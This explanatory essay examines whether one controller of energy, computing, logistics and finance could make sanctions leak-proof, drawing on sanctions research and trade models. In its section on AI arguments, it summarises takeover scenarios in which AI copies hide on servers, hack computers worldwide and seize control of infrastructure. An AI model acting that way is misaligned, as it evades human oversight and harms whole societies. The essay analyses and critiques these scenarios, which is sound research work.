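# Would control of all major infrastructure stop the leakage that weakens sanctions?

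## How do sanctions leak, and what is being claimed about infrastructure control?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance or services with foreign states, firms or people to change their behaviour. An embargo bans trade in some or all goods, and a blockade enforces such a ban by force. These measures usually leak, meaning that the target still gets some of what they were supposed to block. People debating advanced AI now also ask whether one system or coalition that ran energy, computing, logistics and finance together could stop the leaks, and whether the people it cut off would then have to obey.

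Sanctions on Russia have recently leaked through Kyrgyzstan. The European Union bans the sale to Russia of many "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but Kyrgyz firms could still buy them. The EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of the most sensitive of these goods from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the invasion of Ukraine, and Kyrgyz exports of the same class of goods to Russia were 1,200% higher. The EU responded by banning sales to Kyrgyzstan of two products, metal-working machining centres and equipment for switching and routing data. These growth rates do not show how much of Russia's former supply was restored through Kyrgyzstan, since the pre-war trade may have been tiny. According to IntelliNews' *EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*,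 researchers at the Ifo Institute in Munich found that Turkey was the leading route for European military goods bound for Russia, and that China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were also common routes.

### Three ways out of denial

Sanctions, embargoes and blockades are forms of denial, which means withholding goods or services from a target to coerce or weaken it. Switching off a service, such as a payment network or a power line, for the same purpose is also denial. A target can escape denial by getting supplies from third parties, smuggling or using substitutes.

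A third-party supplier is a state or firm outside the denying coalition that trades with the target. Secrieru and Berkok, in *Sanctions, sanctions-busting, and secondary sanctions*, call a target's dealings with such parties to counter the sanctions "sanctions-busting". Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions*, separates suppliers who want profit, such as the Dubai traders who grew rich on commerce with Iran, from those who want a political result, such as the Soviet Union, which sent Cuba huge amounts of aid during the Cold War. He finds political patrons much rarer because the help costs them money. Third-party supply can be legal in the supplier's own country. The Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* reports that when the EU acted against Kyrgyzstan, the Kremlin's spokesman defended the re-exports by saying the country was pursuing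 its own national interests.

Smugglers move goods secretly, in breach of at least one jurisdiction's law. With substitution, the target instead replaces a lost input with another input or method, or uses less.

Iran used all of these in 2012. That spring, the EU cut it off from SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network that most financial institutions use for international payments, and Iran had trouble collecting payment for its fuel exports. According to Early, Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira, kept the lira in Turkish bank accounts and spent it on gold, which the sanctions did not cover. Gold replaced bank transfers (substitution), and Turkey was the third-party supplier. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After the trade drew bad publicity, the gold began moving through Dubai. Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9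 billion in August. Couriers carried most of it, because a traveller could legally bring in up to 50 kilograms per visit. More than 200 ships a day left Dubai for Iran, and Early says the gold was taken on from there in secret (smuggling). The United States responded with secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties that deal with the target, on those who traded precious metals with Iran. These sanctions curbed Turkey's part in the scheme.

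Leakage is the supply that still reaches the target through third-party suppliers or smuggling, measured as a share of what the target received before. Suppose a country imported 100 pumps a month before an embargo. If 30 a month now come through a neighbour and 5 come hidden in other cargo, leakage is 35%. If the country's engineers also learn to repair old pumps, so that it needs 20 fewer new ones a month, the repairs make up for some of the lost imports, but leakage is still 35% because it only counts pumps that get through the embargo.

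Third-party supply and smuggling differ from substitution because they require goods or money to pass through a port, an account, a road or a cable. A controller that held every such passage could in principle stop them. Substitution takes place inside the target country. Russian law, for example, lets the government authorise the use of inventions without the owner's consent and for a symbolic payment. The Council of the European Union complained in its April 2026 decision that this makes Russian industry more resilient. The EU can punish the firms that benefit, but border controls cannot stop a factory from copying a design it already has.

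The division is not clean, because some substitutes come from abroad. Iran's gold did, which is why American pressure on gold traders could hurt Iran. A controller with wide reach could therefore also prevent some substitution by cutting off the supply of replacements. It could not stop the target from using what it already has to make, repair or copy goods, or from doing without them.

### What comprehensive control would mean

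A controller is whoever decides who may use an infrastructure. It may be a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system. Comprehensive control exists when one controller, or a coalition acting as one, decides access to four systems together:

- energy, meaning fuel, power stations, pipelines and the electricity grid;
- computing, meaning data centres, software and the networks that connect them;
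- logistics, meaning ports, ships, railways, lorries and warehouses;
- finance, meaning banks, payment networks, currencies and insurance.

Existing sanctions already restrict access to energy, digital, transport and financial infrastructure. The package that the EU adopted in April 2026 bars EU firms from providing liquefied natural gas terminal services to Russian operators and restricts the sale of cybersecurity services to Russia. It also added 46 vessels to the list of ships barred from EU ports, for a total of 632, and raised the number of Russian banks shut out of the EU market to 70, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

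These measures fall short of comprehensive control because the EU decides access only for people and firms under its own law. For example, the package bans dealings with the Karimun Oil Terminal in Indonesia, which the EU links to evasion of its price cap on Russian oil. The ban binds EU companies, but the EU cannot close the terminal. The extent of control can be measured by the controlled share, which is the fraction of the target's outside supply of an input that the controller can cut off. A coalition can be active in every system and still have a low controlled share in each.

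Imposing sanctions from outside also means continually listing new targets. In February 2025 the EU sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, and its business moved to other Russian entities. The Council of the European Union concluded that listing more exchanges one by one would probably just lead to new ones, and it banned dealings with every crypto service provider established in Russia. The EU still could not apply so broad a rule to dealers elsewhere. Three months later its next package restricted 27 more entities in third countries, again including Kyrgyzstan (KPMG, 2026). The AI scenario takes both quantities to their limit, with the same actor controlling all four systems and close to 100% of each.

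### The argument about AI

Put as a chain of premises, the claim is this:

1. AI systems come to run energy, computing, logistics and finance, either because people hand these systems over or because AI systems take them.
2. Control of a system gives the power to refuse people access to it.
3. Past denial failed because it leaked.
4. Denial under comprehensive control would not leak.
5. So societies would have to comply with whatever the controller demanded.

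Three works on AI risk each contain part of the argument, but none contains all of it. In *Takeover Not Required* (2025), Duncan Sabien discusses the power grid, the financial system and the internet, and argues that competition will lead humans to "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". The essay appeared in a series of signed pieces from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI. For example, two investment firms might have equally good trading systems, but one employs a team to check each recommendation before acting on it and the other simply acts. If the systems trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money, and cautious firms lose out. People then build on each improvement, so removing the system gets harder every year.

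Sabien grants that people could physically switch such systems off, but doubts that they would agree to do it in time. As an example, he recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country held a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. This is weak evidence about how people would act in an emergency, because nothing was at stake if the tribute was skipped. But it shows how early a society can come to depend on a system that it still owns.

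In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems no smarter than people could seize control if there were enough of them. If training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations and running a copy takes 10^14 a second, then the same hardware, running for the same length of time, could supply 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year. They might earn money, recruit human allies, hide on servers that people think are doing ordinary work, and break into computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". Karnofsky also expects people to hand over a good deal of control, since companies would profit from putting AI throughout the economy.

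Both accounts need a further step to reach comprehensive control, because many AI systems run by rival owners are not one controller. Sabien thinks the best system will tend to be used everywhere, but he allows that different places could go on using different systems forever. Karnofsky responds to the hope for a balance of power by saying that AI systems with goals different from ours might coordinate against us. If they did not coordinate, a society refused by one system could turn to another, which would again be leakage through third-party supply.

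*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose access to necessities without a controller, a deliberate scheme or a power grab. In its account, economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over that work, the dependence ends, and with it much of the reason to keep people fed and represented. AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable. People could go hungry in this scenario, but it is not denial in the sense used here, because nobody would be withholding food to extract a concession.

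The work of Kulveit and colleagues is more relevant to counter-leverage, which is the harm that a denied population can do to the controller by withholding or damaging what the controller needs. They expect strikes to lose force once AI can do the strikers' work, and protests to lose force once the state can police without human recruits. If they are right, a controller would lose one of the usual reasons to hold back.

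These works partly support premise 2. Karnofsky's systems can disable equipment, and Sabien's can commandeer resources for their own purposes. Diverting electricity does leave people without it. But holding a society to ransom takes finer control, because the controller must be able to refuse one group while still serving others, and restore the service when that group gives in. Neither author describes that kind of control.

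The reader has to supply the remaining premises. Premise 3 is about sanctions. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), an essay for Cato Unbound, Early argued that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant help from other countries. His claim is weaker than premise 3, because he treats such help as one of several root causes of failure. Premise 4 and the conclusion appear in none of the three works on AI, and the scenarios in those works fit the conclusion poorly. A ransom makes sense only if the controller wants something that the population can still give or refuse. In Karnofsky's scenario, people end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", by military means if need be. The danger in Sabien's essay is a system whose goals are incompatible with human survival, and in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues people cease to matter to the economy.

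### Three tests of success

The word "failed" in premise 3 can mean three things. Denial may fail to stop supply, which is the failure that leakage measures. It may stop supply but cause little harm because the target finds good substitutes. Or it may cause great harm, but the target may still not comply with the controller's demands.

Sanctions can affect a government and its population very differently, as they did in Iraq after the first Gulf War. Early cites a contested estimate that the sanctions contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of civilians, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power with the support of a large network of sanctions-busters. Leaders of sanctioned states, especially authoritarian ones, are good at protecting themselves and shifting the burden to people with no political voice. A single figure for leakage hides this difference, because the same small flow of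 goods may be plenty for a government and almost nothing for its population.

The United States has used sanctions since 1960 to try to bring down Cuba's government, which was still in power when Early wrote his book. Cuban officials estimate that the sanctions have cost the country about $975 billion, a figure experts consider inflated. Early reports that sanctions achieve their goals in only about 23 to 34% of all the cases researchers have counted.

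The argument goes from a claim about supply (premise 4) to a conclusion about compliance without showing that losing supply would cause harm, or that the harm would lead the target to give in. Iraq and Cuba suggest that these gaps are large. But both governments had outside help, Iraq from sanctions-busters and Cuba from Soviet aid during the Cold War, so neither case shows what a society would do with no outside supply.

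## How much of the failure of past sanctions is due to leakage?

Leakage explains some of the failure of past sanctions, probably less than half, though nobody has observed a sanctions regime with no leaks. The best statistical evidence comes from the political scientist Bryan Early, who compared US sanctions that third parties undermined with those they left alone. Trade data from Russia and Iran show how much can get through sanctions, and Iraq held out in 1990 when very little got through.

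### Why third parties keep trading

An embargo raises the price of goods in the target country by making them scarce. Suppose a pump costs $1,000 on the world market and the embargo pushes its price in the target country to $1,500. A trader in a neighbouring country outside the embargo can buy a pump, spend $200 getting it across the border and keep $300. If other neighbours then join the embargo, pumps become scarcer and the remaining traders can charge more. The last few suppliers therefore have the largest profits to lose by joining, and the coalition has to offer them more than those profits to recruit them.

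An embargo on the target's exports creates profits too. When the coalition stops buying, the target has to find other customers, who can demand a discount.

A sanctioned country pays a premium to whoever supplies it, but Early notes in his Cato Unbound essay that dealing with a few large trading partners costs less than searching the world for new ones. A few states can therefore do most of the damage to a sanctions campaign. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early reports that when the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran in the 1990s, the main effect seemed to be higher profits for traders in the UAE.

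The UAE became a US military ally in 1994, and its trade with Iran then grew faster. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* studied 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the sanctioning state were more likely than other countries to increase their trade with the target. Early argues that firms trade where it is profitable, and that an alliance gives their governments political cover.

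Punishing the middlemen may not remove the profit. *The Geometry of Inconvenience and Perverse Equilibria in Trade Networks* (Coopman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) models two groups of countries, with most trade running between the groups. With more than four countries, such a network can settle into outcomes that give more room for profiteering. The paper concludes that secondary sanctions may backfire if they cut sanctions-busting states off from each other and from the world economy, and that offering those states better trading options might be more effective. This result is theoretical, and in practice US secondary sanctions did curb Turkey's gold trade with Iran.

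Researchers call political patrons of a sanctioned state "black knights". Early expects a state to become one only if it has a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable way to help through trade. The Soviet Union, Cold War China and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez all met these conditions when they supported Cuba. China after the Cold War was a partial exception, because it gave Cuba aid alongside profitable trade.

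### Early's estimates

Nearly every theory of sanctions predicts that outside help for the target weakens them, but Early wrote in 2011, in a passage quoted in *Sanctions Enforcement*, that the evidence for this had been "surprisingly weak". He suspected that the effect had been measured badly. Most studies relied on a dataset by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues that recorded, with a single yes or no for each sanctions episode, whether the target had a black knight, meaning a patron that helped it. A country that received help for one year out of ten would look the same as one that received it every year.

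In *Unmasking the Black Knights* (2011), Early instead measured the timing and size of the outside trade, and whether the supplier's motive was political or commercial. He applied these measures to 96 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2006, using a competing-risks analysis. This method separately estimates the chance in any year that the target concedes and the chance that the sender gives up, so it can include sanctions still in force without counting them as failures. According to *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In*, a summary of the article, the old black-knight indicator did not by itself predict failure. Sanctions were much less likely to succeed when political patrons and commercial suppliers were both active.

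Early estimates the effects of trade and aid separately in his book and his Cato Unbound essay, using US sanctions up to 2002. He counts a country as a trade-based sanctions-buster if it dramatically increases its trade with the target after the sanctions begin. He finds that in a year when the target has even one such trading partner, the sanctions are 30% less likely to succeed and the US government is 7% more likely to give up. For example, a 10% chance of success that year would fall to 7%.

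Early also examined changes in the total official development assistance that the target received. A rise of about $230 million in a year made success about 9% less likely and failure 41% more likely. A fall of similar size made success 9% more likely and failure 30% less likely. This is consistent with his finding about black knights, because total aid includes money from donors with no interest in the dispute. The results suggest that extra money helps a government hold out, wherever it comes from.

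These correlations may partly reflect the target's own determination. A government set on resisting will look harder for outside help and be less willing to concede. Fidel Castro, for example, recruited Cuba's patrons. Some of the failures that Early's figures link to outside help might therefore have happened without it.

Early claims that third-party spoilers are one of several causes of sanctions' failure. His estimates support that claim better than the one in the publisher's description of his book, which calls spoilers "the primary cause."

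### Russia since 2022

The growth in Kyrgyz trade with Russia does not show how much of Russia's lost supply such routes restored. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) estimates this for 2022 and 2023, using monthly export data for thousands of product types. It compares sanctioned goods with other goods, exports before the sanctions with exports after them, and exports to Russia and its neighbours with exports to the rest of the world. Making all three comparisons at once helps to separate the effect of sanctions from other changes, such as a general rise in demand in Kazakhstan.

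Exports from the EU and the UK to Russia more than halved. Their exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 20 to 45% more than exports of other goods to the same countries, and new routes appeared within two to four months. About half of the abnormal trade never reached its declared destination. For example, an Austrian firm might declare a shipment to Armenia that crosses Russia by land, and Armenia would have no record of receiving it.

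The extra trade through the three countries, including the goods that vanished on the way, made up for only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. The share was much higher for hundreds of individual products, which matters when a factory needs a specific part. Total leakage was also higher than 10%, because China and Turkey increased their own exports to Russia from mid-2022. Chupilkin and his co-authors found that this increase made up for more of the fall than trade through the three neighbours did.

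Enforcement seems to have had some effect. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the extra trade in sanctioned goods with the three neighbours began to shrink. Goods that usually depend on bank finance also leaked less, which suggests that banks help to enforce sanctions. But the route did not close, and The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* relays a report that shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

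Crude oil leaked far more. These sanctions targeted Russia's exports, so the comparable measure is the share of lost sales that other buyers replaced. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) reports that Russia's seaborne crude exports to coalition countries fell by about 91% in the year after the EU embargo and the G7 price cap of December 2022. Those countries bought about 2 million fewer barrels a day, and about 1.8 million of these reappeared in Asia and Oceania, so other buyers replaced about 90% of the lost sales. The paper assumes much lower replacement for machinery and specialised inputs, between 20 and 50%, but does not estimate that range directly.

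*Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which uses satellite images to measure shipping, notes that Russian crude started going to Indian and Chinese buyers in the spring and summer of 2022, before the embargo began in December. Comparing trade just before and just after the embargo would therefore miss much of the shift.

Finding other buyers for its oil did not restore all of Russia's lost income. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, calculate that the discount on Russia's main crude relative to North Sea oil was about 19 percentage points larger in 2023–2025 than in 2021. If Russia replaced 90% of the lost sales volume at prices 19% lower, it kept about 73% of the income from those sales.

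Morgan and Xia also modelled what would have happened if India and China had behaved differently. Their model has a sanctioning coalition, Russia, India and China combined, and a rest of the world that trades freely. They used oil trade data from 2021 and let each side choose its trade policy. The version in which India and China cooperate with Russia comes closest to what happened. The table shows Russia's loss in three versions, all with a complete embargo by the coalition. The loss is the fall in Russian welfare, roughly the value of what the country can consume.

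| What India and China do | Their purchases (million barrels a day) | Purchases by the rest of the world (million barrels a day) | Russia's welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with Russia | 4.38 | 0.40 | 0.87% |
| Pursue their own interests separately from both sides | 2.32 | 2.17 | 1.45% |
| Join the embargo | 0 | 4.23 | 2.15% |

In the second version, India and China use their position as Russia's main customers to force down the price of its oil, and they buy less of it in the process. This hurts Russia, although they aren't trying to help the coalition. If they joined the embargo instead, Russia's loss would be about two and a half times as large as in the first version. The embargo would still leak heavily, because the rest of the world would buy most of the displaced oil at a steep discount.

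A loss of 2.15% is small for a country at war, but the model covers only crude oil, and a broader embargo would cost Russia more. The model also does not estimate how large a loss would make Russia change its policy.

### Iran's relabelled oil

Iran sells its oil mainly by hiding where it comes from. According to Bhattathiripad and Veetil, who draw on the US Congressional Research Service, roughly 90% of Iran's exports of crude and condensate (a very light oil) reach China through ship-to-ship transfers at sea and relabeling as Malaysian oil. China's recorded imports from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million in 2023, which is more than Malaysia produces.

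The 90% is a share of what Iran still exports, not of its former sales. Still, the extra 0.9 million barrels a day of "Malaysian" oil gives a sense of the scale of the leakage. China's recorded imports from Iran, taken alone, would make the sanctions look far more effective than they were.

War disrupted this trade route in 2026. The Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil reaches the open sea, closed to normal traffic on 28 February, the day strikes began the war. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) estimates that oil flows through the strait between March and early August were about a quarter of their previous level of 16.1 million barrels a day. They fell to 12% of that level in March and recovered to 42% by June. These figures cover all exporters that use the strait, so they do not show how much relabelled Iranian oil still reached China.

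The closure also shows how hard it is to measure leakage when ships hide. A tanker count based on public tracking put traffic at only 6.5% of its usual level, because it missed ships that had gone "dark". An estimate based on the volume of oil was about four times as high. A good deal of oil got out even during a wartime closure of one of the world's best-known chokepoints (places that most traffic must pass through).

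### Wider coalitions and the case of Iraq

If leakage were the main reason sanctions fail, one might expect larger coalitions to succeed more often, since they leave fewer outsiders to trade with the target. Hufbauer argued in his lead essay for the Cato Unbound exchange that coalitions are not terribly helpful. In reply, the political scientist Daniel Drezner distinguished coalitions that act through an international organisation from those that do not. This distinction could matter because an organisation can hold its members to what they agreed, while members of a looser coalition can quietly resume trading.

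However, in a 2009 study using a newer dataset, the political scientists Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones.

Neither result is strong evidence about leakage, because the number of countries in a coalition is a poor measure of how much of the target's supply it controls. Twenty small countries may control less of that supply than one large neighbour. Governments may also build broad coalitions mainly for their hardest disputes, which would make coalitions look less effective than they are. A better test would compare cases by the share of the target's supply that the coalition controlled.

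Eric Lorber, another contributor to the exchange, argued that the United States had found a way to close leaks without building coalitions. Since 2005 it has made foreign firms choose between business with a target such as Iran and access to the American economy, and most have chosen the American economy. But Lorber doubted that even these sanctions would make targets comply, and thought they might harden resistance.

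The embargo on Iraq came closest to being leak-free. The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, days after it invaded Kuwait. That December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had stopped more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. But Iraq was still occupying Kuwait when the US-led coalition began bombing in January 1991.

Iraq is strong evidence that a very tight embargo can fail to win a major concession within a few months, but weaker evidence about a long one. Early finds that targets without outside support are most likely to give in between four and ten years after sanctions begin, and Iraq had been under embargo for only about five months. The sanctions lasted until 2003, but by then Saddam Hussein had built up his network of sanctions-busters. So the sanctions on Iraq were very tight for only a few months, and leakier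 for many years after that.

Smuggling can even help the sanctioning side. *Shadow Economies and the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Early and Peksen, 2020) used data from 1950 to 2005 to study the part of the economy that escapes official control. When this shadow economy grew, sanctions became more likely to succeed against democracies, but their success against other governments did not change significantly. Early and Peksen argue that shadow trade strains public budgets, which hampers democracies most. Goods that get past an embargo may therefore help the people who buy them without helping the government resist.

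### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

Records of sanctions leave out many of the cases in which the threat of sanctions worked best, because a government that gives in when threatened never has sanctions imposed on it. *Sanctions Enforcement* makes this point and adds that targets are especially likely to refuse the sender's demands when they trade very little with it, which is also when sanctions can do the least harm.

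Suppose a country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Forty give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 18 of those eventually concede. A study of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 30%, even though the country got its way in 58 cases out of 100. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the cases they can count differ systematically from the rest.

Leakage also affects which sanctions governments impose. *Opening New Doors* (Wei 2021) argues that governments consider likely sanctions-busting before they decide whether to act. If they drop plans that they expect others to undermine, the record of imposed sanctions omits some of the leakiest cases and understates how many successes leakage has prevented.

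These effects make it hard to predict from the historical success rate of 23 to 34% what leak-proof sanctions could achieve. That rate comes from cases in which governments had already decided to resist, often knowing that help was available. Some governments that defied a leaky embargo might have given in to a credible threat of a complete one.

### How much failure could a leak-proof regime remove?

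A rough calculation from Early's figures assumes that every past sanctions episode had a trade-based sanctions-buster throughout, and that removing it would raise the overall success rate by the same proportion as the yearly chance of success. Dividing the actual success rate of 23–34% by 0.7, to undo the 30% reduction, gives about 33–49%. Between 13 and 22% of the failures would then become successes.

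If every target had also received the extra aid in Early's example, removing that aid too would raise the success rate to about 36–53%, turning 17–29% of the failures into successes. Robert Pape, a political scientist whom Early cites, counts successes more strictly and argues that the true rate is probably in single digits. By the trade calculation, a rate of 9% would rise only to about 13%.

Assuming that every target had outside help makes these estimates too high, since some had none. The estimates are also too high if determined governments are better at finding help. On the other hand, Early's 30% is the effect of a single sanctions-buster, and a target with several might gain more. His comparison group also had some leakage, because he counts only countries that greatly increased their trade with a target as sanctions-busters, and a target without one could still carry on its ordinary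 trade with the rest of the world.

Stopping the kind of outside help that Early measured would therefore have prevented at most a little under a third of past failures. A sanctions regime that stopped all outside supply might prevent more, since it would go far beyond anything in his data. Its effect would depend on whether the last few per cent of supply matter much more to the target than the first.

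## How does the harm change as control approaches 100 percent?

Harm usually grows faster as the controlled share nears 100%, because each supplier the controller takes over leaves the target with fewer alternatives. How much faster depends on how well the target can replace what it loses. Standard trade models suggest that losing the last few per cent of foreign supply can do more harm than losing the first half, especially in finance. Domestic production limits the harm for most goods, and stockpiles delay it.

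### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a user can replace one input or supplier with another. Suppose Korean pumps become 1% more expensive relative to Turkish ones. If buyers then raise the ratio of Turkish to Korean pumps they buy by 6%, the elasticity is 6. If they raise it by only 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5, and the two kinds of pump are poor replacements for each other.

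Most models assume that the elasticity of substitution stays the same however scarce an input becomes. In these models, if the elasticity is above 1, users can do without an input entirely by accepting higher costs. If it is 1 or below, production stops when the input runs out, however much users have of everything else. For example, a bakery can easily switch between two brands of flour, but it can't replace its oven with more flour.

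### Losing foreign suppliers

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how much harm a powerful state or coalition could do by cutting off a small country's supplies. It treats each kind of foreign supply as a basket of products from many countries. The basket's price index is the lowest cost of getting one unit of useful supply from it. The index rises when a supplier leaves, because buyers must then use products that suit them less well.

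To calculate the index, economists add up one number for each supplier, in proportion to what the buyer spends with that supplier. If the controller withdraws suppliers that had a share w of the spending, the total shrinks to 1 − w of its former size. The last step converts this total back into a price by raising it to the power 1/(1 − s), where s is the elasticity between foreign suppliers. The new price index, as a multiple of the old one, is therefore:

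(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1))

In this formula, w is the controlled share. Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and non-financial services, and at 1.78 for financial services, which include payments, insurance and the safekeeping of securities. The table gives the multiple for several values of w.

| Controlled share of foreign supply | Goods and other services (s = 6) | Financial services (s = 1.78) |
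|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 370 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Each time the controller halves the supply outside its control, the price index rises by 15% for goods and 140% for finance. Going from 90% to 95% control therefore raises the index by the same proportion as going from zero to 50%, because both halve the remaining supply.

For example, suppose a country buys goods from 20 equally good foreign suppliers. Losing one of them raises the price index by 1%. When only two are left, losing one raises it by 15%. Losing the last makes the index infinite, which means the country can't buy foreign goods at any price.

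The finance figures are very sensitive to the elasticity. The 1.78 is a weighted average of published estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. At 95% control, an elasticity of 1.6 would give a multiple of about 147, and 2.2 about 12. If foreign financial services were easier to replace, with an elasticity of 3, the multiple would be only 4.5. The 370 in the table is therefore better read as "prohibitively expensive" than as a forecast.

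Goods may also be harder to replace than the table suggests. At an elasticity of 2, the lowest that Clayton and colleagues test, the multiples for 85, 95 and 99% control become about 7, 20 and 100.

Leakage can exceed 5% even when the controlled share is 95%, because the other 5% is what uncontrolled suppliers sold before the cut-off, and they can sell more afterwards. Clayton and colleagues assume constant prices, so the target can buy as much as it likes from these suppliers at the old price. The formula understates the harm if the suppliers charge a premium or don't have enough to sell.

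### How home production limits the harm

A country can also turn to its own producers. To include them, Clayton and colleagues use a second elasticity, h, between home and foreign supply. If m is the share of a sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers, the cut-off raises the logarithm of the sector's overall price index by:

(1/(1 − h)) × log(1 − m + m(1 − w)^((h − 1)/(s − 1)))

Inside the second logarithm, 1 − m stands for home supply, which the controller leaves alone. The rest stands for foreign supply, which changes as w rises. The value of h is set at half of s, giving 3 for goods and 0.89 for finance, because home products tend to replace foreign ones less well than products from another foreign country do.

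The table applies the formula to a sector that spends 30% of its budget on foreign supply. The last column shows the result if home financial services could replace foreign ones as easily as other foreign services can (h = 1.78).

| Controlled share of foreign supply | Goods (h = 3) | Finance (h = 0.89) | Finance (h = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.087 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.118 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
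| 99% | 0.145 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.178 | no limit | 0.46 |

Each of these terms covers a single sector and has not yet been weighted by the sector's size or converted into lost profits. A term of 0.087 means that the sector's inputs cost about 9% more overall. Even total control of foreign goods raises the term only to 0.178, which means that inputs cost about 20% more, because the country can still use what it makes at home.

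The last percentage point of control still matters a great deal for goods. Going from 99 to 100% adds 0.033 to the term, slightly more than going from 85 to 95%. But the total is still modest, and a target that can withstand goods costing 16% more can probably withstand 20%.

Finance has no ceiling in the middle column because its elasticity there, 0.89, is below 1. Home services therefore cannot fully replace foreign ones, and the cost rises without limit as foreign services disappear. But the 0.89 comes from the paper's rule of halving s, not from a direct measurement. According to the paper's appendix, the unbounded losses follow from assuming a constant elasticity, and a model in which it varies would be more realistic in such extreme cases.

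With an elasticity of 1.78 between home and foreign finance, raising control from 95 to 100 percent adds little harm. A buyer who can switch to a home supplier as easily as to another foreign one cares only about the total supply left, and the last 5 percent of foreign supply is small compared with home supply. Harm therefore rises steeply near complete control only if home supply is a worse replacement than another foreign supplier.

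### The loss to a whole country

Clayton and colleagues weight each sector's term by its share of spending, then multiply the sum by 4 to get a figure for the whole country. They use 4 because they assume costs equal 80% of a firm's revenue, so a 1% rise in input costs lowers profits by about 4%.

In the average country in 2019, finance accounted for 5% of spending. Foreign suppliers provided 17% of the finance and 21% of everything else. A coalition of the United States and its main allies, including the euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan, supplied 78% of the foreign finance and 54% of everything else that came from abroad. With these averages, the formula implies that a complete cut-off by the coalition would lower profits by about 17%. The loss of finance would cause about 40% of that drop, despite finance's small share of spending.

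National income would fall by much less. In the simplest version of the model, profits make up a fifth of national income, and the rest is payments for local labour and other local resources, which a foreign power cannot cut. A 17% fall in profits therefore reduces national income by about 3%. The same calculation for higher levels of control gives the following results.

| Controlled share of all foreign supply | Fall in profits | Fall in national income |
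|---|---|---|
| 85% | 27% | 5% |
| 95% | 37% | 7% |
| 99% | 47% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The jump in harm as control reaches 100 percent comes from finance. If home financial services were better substitutes for foreign ones, as in the last column of the earlier table, total control would lower national income by about 8%. So even an "infinite" price for foreign finance in the model means a loss of at most a fifth of income, which would be a deep depression.

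This result assumes the controller has no power inside the country. Clayton and colleagues state in their proof that home goods are never cut off. A controller that ran the target's own electricity grid and payment system could break that assumption, because home producers need both. If the controller stopped all foreign goods and also caused blackouts that doubled the cost of making goods at home, the sector's costs would rise to about 2.4 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times if home production were unharmed. Wages would also fall as workplaces closed. The model's ceilings therefore apply to a controller that acts only at the border.

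The estimates also describe the medium run, after firms have chosen new suppliers and adjusted how much of each input they use, and they count only direct purchases from the controlling countries. When a country buys Vietnamese goods that contain Chinese parts, for example, the model treats the goods as entirely Vietnamese. China could do more harm than the estimates suggest if it also withheld those parts.

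Clayton and colleagues use "power" to mean the loss a controller can threaten, because that is the most the controller can demand. In their model, a firm accepts any demand that harms it less than being cut off would. This assumption suits a bank choosing between one sanctioned client and access to dollars better than it suits governments, as Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait showed.

### How much a small outside supplier is worth

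If the steep part of the curve is real, a target can gain a lot of security from a small alternative. Clayton and colleagues apply this to Russia. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own messaging system for banks and began to reduce its dependence on Western finance. In one data series, the American coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93% to 84%. Russia also spent less on foreign finance overall. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the two changes together roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and suggest this might partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect.

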